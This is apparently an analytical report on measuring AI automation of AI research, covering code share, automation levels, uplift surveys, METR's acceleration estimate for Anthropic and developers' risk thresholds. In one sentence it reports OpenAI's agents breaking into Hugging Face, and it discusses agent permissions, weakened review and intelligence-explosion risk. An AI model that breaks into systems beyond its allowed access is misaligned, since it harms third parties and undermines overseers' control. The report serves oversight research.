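| Unit | Kinds of task, rated on a six-level scale | Individual tasks that succeed or fail |
| Judge | Claude | An AI classifier, at least in the September figures |
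| Month | August 2026 | October 2026 |

The same company could report both figures. For example, its researchers might have 100 tasks of equal length and give 50 to agents. If the agents complete 23 without help, they have completed 46% of the tasks they received. If they also do most of the work on three more, after a person corrects a mistake, AI has led 26% of all 100 tasks.

Both companies' methods nevertheless draw on Epoch AI's work. Anthropic uses its automation levels, and OpenAI's September post sorts agents' work with its list of research activities. The list has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. OpenAI applied the list to the tokens its agents processed and found that every kind of activity had grown since January, although high-level planning was still a very small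 fraction of the agents' output.

But token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. An agent may write 50,000 tokens of code to carry out a choice that took one sentence. If AI began to choose the research direction, its planning might still account for very few tokens. The phases are more useful when combined with Anthropic's levels, because together they can show who leads each part of the research.

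### What the share of code hides

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest of these figures to collect, since a company can label changes to its code automatically. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, but a headline in The Decoder put the figure at over 90%. A dashboard should record whether the figure counts lines or code changes, and whether it covers all the code AI produces or only the code the company keeps.

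The gap between 80% of code and 26% of research work at Anthropic has several likely causes. Much of research is not coding, and a person may plan a program in detail before Claude writes it. AI can also write a high share of code without replacing any human work. If a researcher writes 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%, even though the researcher writes as much as before.

The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how carefully people review it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. If the company relaxed its reviews to clear the backlog, AI's share of the code might hardly change, but oversight would be weaker. The share doesn't measure how much the extra code speeds up research either.

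Chan and colleagues cite a figure from Alphabet, Google's parent company, that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. This covers the whole company, including products unrelated to building AI models, so it can't be used as the share of research that AI does at Google DeepMind. It also isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure, which counts merged code rather than new code. Google's internal task-length figure, which Naam used, measures AI's ability to do the work rather than the share of the work it does.

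Toner and colleagues found that this information depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A dashboard should include entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese developers, marked "no comparable figure" where a company has not published one. Omitting those developers would make an industry average look more complete than it is, and entering zero for them would be worse.

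### Signs in staffing, spending and permissions

Organisational records can show that AI is taking over work even if nobody rates individual tasks. They are less direct evidence than the index, but a company cannot change them just by choosing a more generous judge.

**Researchers' time.** To track the shift from doing research to directing and checking AI, Chan and colleagues suggest reporting both the mean and the median percentage of time researchers spend on each activity, since a few heavy users of AI can change the mean even if most researchers work as before. OpenAI has seen a related decline in requests for technical support. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.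 Such records take little effort to keep and are hard to distort, but they cover only one kind of help.

Researchers can use surveys to explain changes that time records cannot. When Anthropic studied its own engineers, it found them taking on work outside their usual expertise and tasks they had previously neglected. If AI mostly does work that nobody had time for, researchers' hours may stay the same while AI's share of total work grows. Some engineers also worried about losing deep technical skills or becoming less able to supervise Claude.

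**Headcount.** Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers by team and leaving out staff who build products on top of existing models. A fall in one team's headcount could show which part of the research needs fewer people. Differences between researchers may change before total headcount does. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000, nearly 12 times as much. A growing gap could mean that a few people who direct many agents are doing much more of the research. But OpenAI's definition of "researcher" includes project managers and some support staff, so part of the gap reflects different jobs.

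**Compute for internal agents.** By the time of OpenAI's November post, median use had reached $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. Both figures are based on OpenAI's customer prices, and The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI does not disclose what it costs to run the agents. If prices halve while researchers use twice as much AI, the dollar amounts stay the same, so a dashboard also needs to measure the quantity used.

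In mid-August, OpenAI's research agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. This is a large change in how the company operates, but runtime includes unproductive hours as well as productive ones, so it does not show that agents did three-quarters of the research. Anthropic's closest figure is about 30,000 agents active at the same time on its most heavily used internal platform. This figure counts agents at one moment rather than total hours, so it cannot be converted into OpenAI's measure, or the reverse.

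Records of compute use should cover all of a company's models. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59% in a week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline. A dashboard that tracked only the newest model would have shown a sharp slowdown, although most of that computing power had moved to other research.

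**Compute's share of research spending** rises with larger training runs as well as with greater use of AI research agents, so a more useful measure is spending on agents as a share of combined spending on agents and research staff. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, this ratio is 23% when that person uses $600 of AI a day and 55% at $2,400. If the $2,400 is at list prices and running the agents costs OpenAI half that, the ratio is 38% instead of 55%. OpenAI's November post already compares agent use with the cost of human labour, so the company could report this ratio regularly.

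**Permissions.** A list of what agents may do without approval could cover changing shared code, starting experiments, using compute, altering safety monitoring and launching a full training run. For each action, it should give the limit and say who must approve anything beyond it. One simple number to track is the most compute an agent may use without approval. If that limit rose from 100 to 10,000 chip-hours, agents would have far more freedom even if their share of the work stayed the same. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. A permission list would show when any of that changed.

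### A common definition, applied to one project

Companies could compare their figures if they all reported the same quantity: the percentage of research work that AI leads or does alone, with each task weighted by the hours an experienced member of the team would need without AI. In symbols:

AI's share = hours of work at AL4 or AL5 ÷ hours of all research work

Weighting by hours stops thousands of small tasks from swamping a few large ones. It also makes it harder to raise the figure by splitting one job into many. The definition needs some rules to go with it:

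1. Every three months, take a random sample of several hundred tasks from everything research staff and their agents did, including work that nobody gave to AI.
2. Rate each task from AL0 to AL5, and record who planned it, who did most of it and how often a person stepped in.
3. If an AI attempt fails and a person does the work instead, count the task as the person's. List tasks with unclear outcomes separately.
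4. Report each of Epoch AI's six phases as well as the total.
5. Keep work that nobody would have done without AI out of the main figure, and report its size.
6. Have staff rate part of the sample without seeing the AI judge's ratings, and have another company's model rate it too.

Suppose a team tests whether a new way of filtering training data makes a small model better at mathematics. The work would take an experienced researcher 100 hours without AI.

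| Phase | Task | Hours | Level | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose the question and approve the compute | 5 | AL1 | People decided, with a little help from AI |
| Design | Plan the comparison | 15 | AL3 | A researcher and AI planned it together |
| Build | Write the data filter | 25 | AL4 | An agent wrote it, and a researcher corrected two errors |
| Build | Adapt the training code | 10 | AL4 | An agent completed it without help |
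| Run | Launch and monitor the training runs | 20 | AL4 | An agent completed it without help |
| Analyse | Explain why two runs disagreed | 15 | AL3 | A researcher found the cause using AI's charts |
| Communicate | Write up the results | 10 | AL3 | AI drafted the text and a researcher rewrote parts |

AI led 55 of the 100 hours, so its share under the common definition is 55%. Other measures of the same project give very different results:

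| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Tasks that AI led, with every task counting equally | 43% |
| Hours of work that agents completed without help | 30% |
| Success rate without help on the three tasks given to agents | 67% |
| Hours of work at "AI collaborates" or above | 95% |
| Lines of code written by AI, if the researcher's corrections made up 4% | 96% |

Suppose the agents also run 40 hours' worth of extra checks that the team would never have done by hand. Counting these would raise AI's share to 68%, even though people did as much work as before. The extra checks may be valuable, but including them would make it look as if AI had taken over more of the existing work.

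The hours will always be estimates, and they will get harder to estimate as people forget how long the work took without AI. Companies could use broad bands, such as one to four hours, and keep a fixed set of example tasks for each band. They should also estimate how long the work would take someone who knows the project, since newcomers take much longer.

A serious drawback of weighting by hours is that important decisions often take little time. If AI led everything in the example except choosing the question and approving compute, its share would be 95%. Handing over those last five hours would add only five percentage points, but people would no longer be setting the project's direction. The dashboard therefore needs a separate line for the "Decide" phase.

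## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI progress

AI can do most of the work in a project without making it much faster. In the data-filter example, AI led 55 of the 100 hours. Even if those hours fell to zero, people would still need the other 45, so the project could go at most 2.2 times faster. A dashboard therefore needs to estimate uplift and acceleration as well as AI's share of the work. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's output. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period.

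### What happens when coding becomes eight times faster

The limit in that example follows from Amdahl's law, which can be written as a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8. Coding then takes up just 11% of the researcher's time, so even instant coding would raise the speed-up only to 2.

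The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In practice they may shift effort to tasks that AI has made faster, for example by coding ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Suppose a researcher still codes for half the day and now produces eight times as much code. If extra code can partly replace other work, the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, puts the researcher's total output at 8^0.5, or 2.8 times what it was. If the extra code is useless, output has not risen. The uplift from a coding tool therefore depends on how people use the time it saves.

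### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling researchers' output does not double the pace of AI progress, because experiments also need compute and some progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by an AI safety research group, offers a rough conversion in two steps:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

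overall progress = 2/3 × software progress + 1/3

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would have been without AI's help. The final third stands for growth in training compute, which the formula assumes AI does not speed up. With experiment compute unchanged, the conversion gives these results:

| Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.27× | 1.18× |
| 2.83× | 1.77× | 1.51× |
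| 4× | 2.14× | 1.76× |
| 5.3× | 2.50× | 2.00× |
| 10× | 3.55× | 2.70× |

The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Across that range, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast, and doubling the pace could take an uplift of 3.7 to 21 times. The conversion is useful for checking whether two estimates can both be true, but it is too imprecise to turn a survey answer into a measurement of progress.

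### What researchers report in surveys

The easiest way to estimate uplift is to ask people. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked separately about gains in speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) and in value (how much more useful work people produce with AI). The median reported speed gain was 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

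AI can increase a researcher's speed by more than it increases the value of their work. Suppose that in one week a researcher spends 30 hours on core research, which AI does not affect, and 10 hours using AI to build charts and tools that would have taken 90 hours by hand. The same work would take 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so AI made the researcher 3 times as fast. But if the charts and tools are only as useful as 26 hours of core research, the week's work was worth 56 hours of core research, or 1.4 times what the researcher could have produced in 40 hours without AI. Value is the better measure for a dashboard because it is closer to what a researcher contributes to progress, although people find it harder to judge.

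METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff, who know how far people have overestimated AI's help in the past, reported smaller value gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

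The survey's median respondent put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. If METR surveys the same people again in 2027, it can compare their forecasts with their later answers. METR suggests that AI companies survey managers or staff who study productivity, because they may judge the gains more soberly than the people using the tools.

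### The fourfold gain at Anthropic

Anthropic has run its own, less careful surveys. The ones in its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey in it provided little evidence about risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

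In a Slack poll of about 130 Anthropic staff, the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output from Claude Mythos Preview. But in April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It estimated that a doubling would require an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed.

Redwood Research replied that these statements are inconsistent if "fourfold" means what it appears to mean. One strict meaning is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff worked four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this serial labour acceleration. By its formula, a fourfold acceleration of this kind would speed up AI progress by about 1.75 times, and a 5.3-fold acceleration would double it, which is far below 40.

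Looser interpretations of the speedup give larger estimates. Staff may have estimated how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI, which includes tasks they would never have done by hand. Or they may have estimated how many extra colleagues it would take to replace the AI. Hiring three more people is worth much less than making one person four times faster, because colleagues have to coordinate. Redwood Research's low-confidence guess for serial acceleration at the time was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It said that learning the true figure was 4x would shorten its median forecast for automating coding from four years to 1.3 years.

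A company can remove most of this ambiguity by publishing the exact question it asked. Until it does, a dashboard should label self-reported gains as staff opinion and leave them out of any calculation of the pace of progress.

### What controlled trials have shown

Trials avoid the problem of self-report by measuring how long people take. In 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. According to Thomas Kwa of METR, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools explains part of the slowdown.

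The size of that error, about 40 percentage points, is the best reason not to take surveys at face value. But the result is weak evidence about uplift today, because the developers used models that are now several generations old. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described newer data in which AI appeared to speed developers up, but by then the method had become less reliable. Kwa writes that developers now prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could not run a trial to measure the gain.

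Selection bias makes a trial underestimate how much AI speeds up developers. Those who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse to work without it, or to hold back tasks they would hate to do by hand, which leaves the trial with people and tasks that gain less. Each task done without AI also costs the organiser more as the gap between working with and without AI grows.

A company could get around this by comparing its newest model with the previous one, since few people would refuse to use the previous model for a few weeks. If one generation multiplied output by 1.2 and the next by 1.3, the two together would multiply it by about 1.6. Multiplying these estimates compounds any error, and a trial of a few weeks would miss slower effects, such as researchers choosing more ambitious projects. The dashboard would still gain a measured change at every release, which it currently lacks.

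### Inferring uplift from the amount of code

Company records can show what people produce, and using them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2, even if AI helps only with coding. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

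Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that new code is as useful per line as old code, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. The main unknown is how easily coding can replace other research work, such as planning. But the answer hardly affects the estimate, as three of his cases show:

| How well coding replaces other work | Implied gain in coding speed | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
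|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write this much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If coding is a good substitute, a smaller gain in speed is enough to make them spend most of the day coding. The two effects nearly cancel when output rises about eightfold. Records of how researchers spend their time would show which row is closest to the truth.

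Amdahl's law in its strictest form does not fit the data. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would never write more than twice as much code as before, however fast coding became. Either the eightfold figure includes a lot of less important code, or people have changed how they do research.

Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up minor code much more than important code. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' accepted changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the recent growth. This is because AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8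 and 8 times the old level within two quarters.

The most damaging objection is that researchers may be writing code that hardly advances the research. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Some people may write such code because they enjoy coding with AI. A reader of Kwa's note describes a similar effect in product development, where a team can now test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, which by Redwood Research's formula would have made overall progress about 1.4 times as fast in spring 2026.

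Lines of code are therefore weak evidence unless someone checks what the code is used for. A company could sample a few hundred merged changes each quarter and record how many contributed to an experiment that affected a later decision. If the estimated total of such changes grew as fast as the amount of code, Kwa's inference would be much stronger.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

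The methods described so far estimate how much AI helps researchers and then infer the effect on progress. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR instead measured how quickly the company's models improved and then investigated why.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
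|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise METR |
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

At 1.9 times the old pace, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how far it applies to more complex work. Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the estimate, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

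In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that one of its leading indicators implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. Most readers couldn't tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97, so the people who maintain a dashboard should ask for the number.

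The baseline needs to be equally precise. AP (2026) described Anthropic as working about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the latest year with the twelve months before it. Bot Mutiny's dates cover 19 months. If progress was already speeding up during 2025, twice the average pace over those 19 months would be less than twice the pace of autumn 2025.

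### How to compare the slope of an index across two periods

Anthropic's index, AECI, uses the same statistical method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical digest, explains that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

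Analysts look for acceleration by plotting the best scores against time and fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it. The ratio of the slopes is the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent slope on METR's chart as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, the index used to rise by about 15 points a year.

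The result depends on how the analyst treats sudden jumps. Mythos Preview scored much higher than the models before it. If the lines have to meet at the break, the second line must be steep to reach the later scores, but it can be flatter if the analyst allows a one-off jump. For instance, a four-point jump in a 29-point year leaves 25 points of steady growth, or about 1.6 times the old rate. When dprkay refitted the chart with a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one, and the line also fit the data well. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

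The date of the break also matters, because someone who picks it after seeing the scores will tend to choose the one that makes the change look largest. Ho and colleagues' simulations show how easily this kind of analysis can raise a false alarm. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't account for these choices, so plotting the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 represents the uncertainty better. A dashboard's maintainers should fix the break date and the treatment of jumps in advance, and publish the ratio under at least one alternative.

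### Why internal models change the picture

The evidence for a sustained acceleration is weaker when only public models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public scores could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are added, because their scores continue to climb steeply. Including the most recent of these models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report.

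But including internal models can exaggerate the change in slope if the chart dates older and newer models differently. Suppose it dates older models by their public release and the newest ones by the day staff first used them. If the newest model would have reached the public two months later, its 29-point gain would be spread over 14 months instead of 12. The slope would fall to about 25 points a year, and the ratio from 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic could resolve this by giving both dates for every model.

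The additional points are not fully independent either. dprkay notices that two internal models have the same dates as public ones, and infers that each internal model and its public counterpart are different versions from the same training run. Two scores from the same run are more useful for estimating the noise in the index than the trend.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before, an 80% share means that AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and that progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace.

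The most direct way to find out what caused a gain is to ask the staff involved. Anthropic interviewed staff about Mythos Preview's gains in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research". Such interviews may identify a single breakthrough that AI had no direct part in, but they are less likely to identify hundreds of small time savings from AI, such as faster debugging, that gave researchers more time to find it. Anthropic also said it could not substantiate the finding publicly because the details would reveal its research.

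Another approach is to check whether AI helps researchers enough to produce the speedup. By Redwood Research's formula, AI would have to raise labour output about 4.2-fold to speed up overall progress 1.8-fold. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10 after several months of fast progress.

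Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but it is weak support for it because people have judged their own gains so poorly. Kwa's estimate for the spring was 2.5. For AI to account for 80% of a doubling, the true figure would have had to rise well above that by October. This is possible, given the rapid growth in code and the large improvement in Anthropic's internal models over the summer. But there is no careful public measurement of uplift at Anthropic in the autumn, which would be the most useful number a company could add to METR's estimate.

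If AI caused only half of the speed-up, the uplift needed under Redwood Research's formula would be about 2.8, close to what Kwa inferred from the code. So the public evidence on uplift fits AI causing 50% of the speed-up at least as well as it fits 80%. METR saw more than the public did, and its higher guess may be based on stronger evidence.

### Rival explanations

**More compute.** Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

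Under Redwood Research's formula, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. It does so if labour and experiment compute both rise 2.5-fold. Labour alone would have made software progress 1.66 times as fast, which is 44% of the increase, and compute alone would have supplied 34%. The remaining 22% comes from the two rising together, and the data don't determine how to divide it between them. If the company bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also an indirect cause of the whole increase. A dashboard should mainly report how much each input grew and treat the percentage as secondary.

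Tadepalli's argument starts from what Anthropic had reason to do. Quarterly records of compute for experiments would show whether it did so.

**New training methods.** nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the whole frontier speeding up twice, and both may have had the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough to help much.

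This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since Epoch AI dates the industry's faster pace to April 2024, near the start of METR's baseline. METR suggests the gap could also exist because earlier scores may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's models, or because those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

Anthropic's pretraining loss improved unusually fast from August to November 2026. This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning explains everything, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. Larger models or more compute could explain some of the improvement, but a late arrival of reasoning training could not easily explain it.

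*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of model, so part of its lead may have come from a one-time increase in size. The article speculates that training took about 10^27 operations, though Anthropic has since said that outsiders tend to overestimate its compute. Hiring may also have contributed. dprkay notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor.

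**Tuning to benchmarks.** Anthropic may train its models in ways that favour its internal tests, which would raise AECI faster than real ability. The speed-up also appears in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, as nostalgebraist observes, so tuning to internal tests cannot be the only cause. But public tests have some of the same bias. Epoch AI warned that, during the 2024 acceleration, progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The same caution applies here.

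### Evidence that would separate the causes

Several causes probably operate at once, so the aim is to estimate their sizes rather than to pick a winner. Each one predicts something different about data that companies already hold or could collect:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | Teams with a new model pull ahead of teams still waiting for it, and the pace keeps rising as models improve |
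| More compute for experiments | Compute per researcher grew faster after October 2025, and teams whose budgets stayed flat sped up less |
| Late gains from reasoning training | Most gains come from reinforcement learning, and the pace settles at a new constant level |
| A larger class of model | One jump, with little acceleration among models of the same size |
| Tuning to benchmarks | The gains shrink on new tests that nobody at the company has seen |

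The shape of the curve will help decide between the first explanation and the third. A single gain from new training methods gives a steeper straight line, while AI that improves AI should make the line bend upwards. The scores are so noisy that it could take another year to see the difference. dprkay adds that researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and that improvements to pretraining may take three to six months to appear in a finished model. Today's AI will therefore affect the index only after a delay.

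Staggered access would give an answer sooner. A company could give a new internal model to a random half of its research teams for the first six weeks and compare how many useful results each half produces. Both halves would have the same training methods, benchmarks and larger models to study, so these could not explain a difference between them. The company would need to hold each team's compute budget steady and judge the results without knowing which teams had the model.

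Companies may dislike delaying access for half their staff, but security restrictions already force some of them to limit access. When OpenAI limited access to Astra in August, it might have been able to make a rough comparison of this kind if some teams kept the model while others lost it.

### What the acceleration says about the feedback loop

The cause of the speed-up also affects what to expect next. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. If AI caused most of the speed-up, the first step is much stronger than Davidson had thought. That would also be evidence against the strictest claims about compute, which hold that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments. Compute could still become a bottleneck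 later.

Anyone who doubts that AI caused the faster progress has to explain it another way. If new training methods made improvements easier to find, the third step is stronger than it seemed, because the same effort now produces more progress. In the simple model, r roughly measures this step, and a higher r makes a runaway more likely once AI does all the research. Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation of AI research sooner, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

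If Anthropic instead sped up mainly by giving researchers more compute, it would have to keep adding compute to keep accelerating, and chip supply would limit how long it could do so. Tadepalli concludes that this explanation favours regulations that restrict compute for research. A dashboard should therefore plot the growth of experiment compute on the same chart as the acceleration, with the same start date.

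## Summarising evaluations against risk thresholds

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a risk threshold, so METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is directly relevant to it. Other developers also have thresholds for automated research. Developers publish evidence of how close they are to their thresholds in system cards, which describe the tests on a new model, and in risk reports, which cover all of a company's models at a given date. These documents are long. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages. A dashboard has to reduce each threshold to one line that shows how close the company is to it and how reliable that assessment is.

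### How developers define the threshold

| Developer and version | Threshold | Baseline | What a crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress goes twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much | No unilateral promise to slow or stop |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | AI is worth a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" to every researcher | The same researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
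| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | A halt to development until adequate safeguards exist |
| Google DeepMind acceleration level, September 2025 | Use of AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates, without a number | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
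| Google DeepMind automation level, September 2025 | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google | A human team at similar cost | The same review, with stricter security |
| Amazon, February 2025 | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models | None | No deployment without adequate safeguards |

Meta's February 2025 framework had no threshold for automated research. The wording of the 2025 frameworks may no longer be current. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

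Some of these thresholds concern ability and others concern results. Testers can check whether AI could replace a research team before the company tries it. A company can confirm that the pace of progress has doubled only afterwards, so such a threshold is a lagging indicator. The second form of OpenAI's "Critical" level has the same problem. At a fifth of the time it took to get from o1 to o3, each generation would take about four weeks, so the company could produce three more during three months of confirmation.

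Anthropic's wording partly avoids the delay because, as Cotra explains, the threshold covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects to be twice as fast. She adds that it only has to be plausible that AI automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause. This low standard of proof suits an early warning, since nobody has yet separated the causes cleanly.

Whether progress passes a threshold can depend solely on the choice of baseline. Suppose a company's capability index rose 12 points in one year and 16 in the next, before AI contributed much to research, and now rises 30 points a year. That is 2.1 times the average of the two earlier years, which passes a twofold threshold, but only 1.9 times the faster year, which does not. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace as its baseline, while METR compared recent progress with the average from March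 2024 to October 2025. A ratio of 2 on METR's baseline could therefore be less than 2 on Anthropic's. Brinsa notes that relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may have made the later increase look larger than it was.

Companies also change the wording of their thresholds. Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new version harder to parse but acceptable. The change to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons had a clearer effect. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote that its models may give such people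 significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. A dashboard that recorded only "not crossed" before and after the change would not show that the threshold had changed.

Mowshowitz expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that good evidence can justify a looser rule, but thinks the case for one should be much stronger when a model is about to cross the threshold. The original purpose of thresholds was to agree in advance what would happen if a model reached them.

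At Anthropic, the consequences of crossing a threshold have become less definite. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a criticism from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies. Calvin says the third version of the policy dropped unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Crossing a threshold can still have practical effects without a halt. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet a "Critical" threshold, the one for cybersecurity, and that it required stronger safeguards. Constantin puts the extra compute for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

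### Anthropic's case in August 2026

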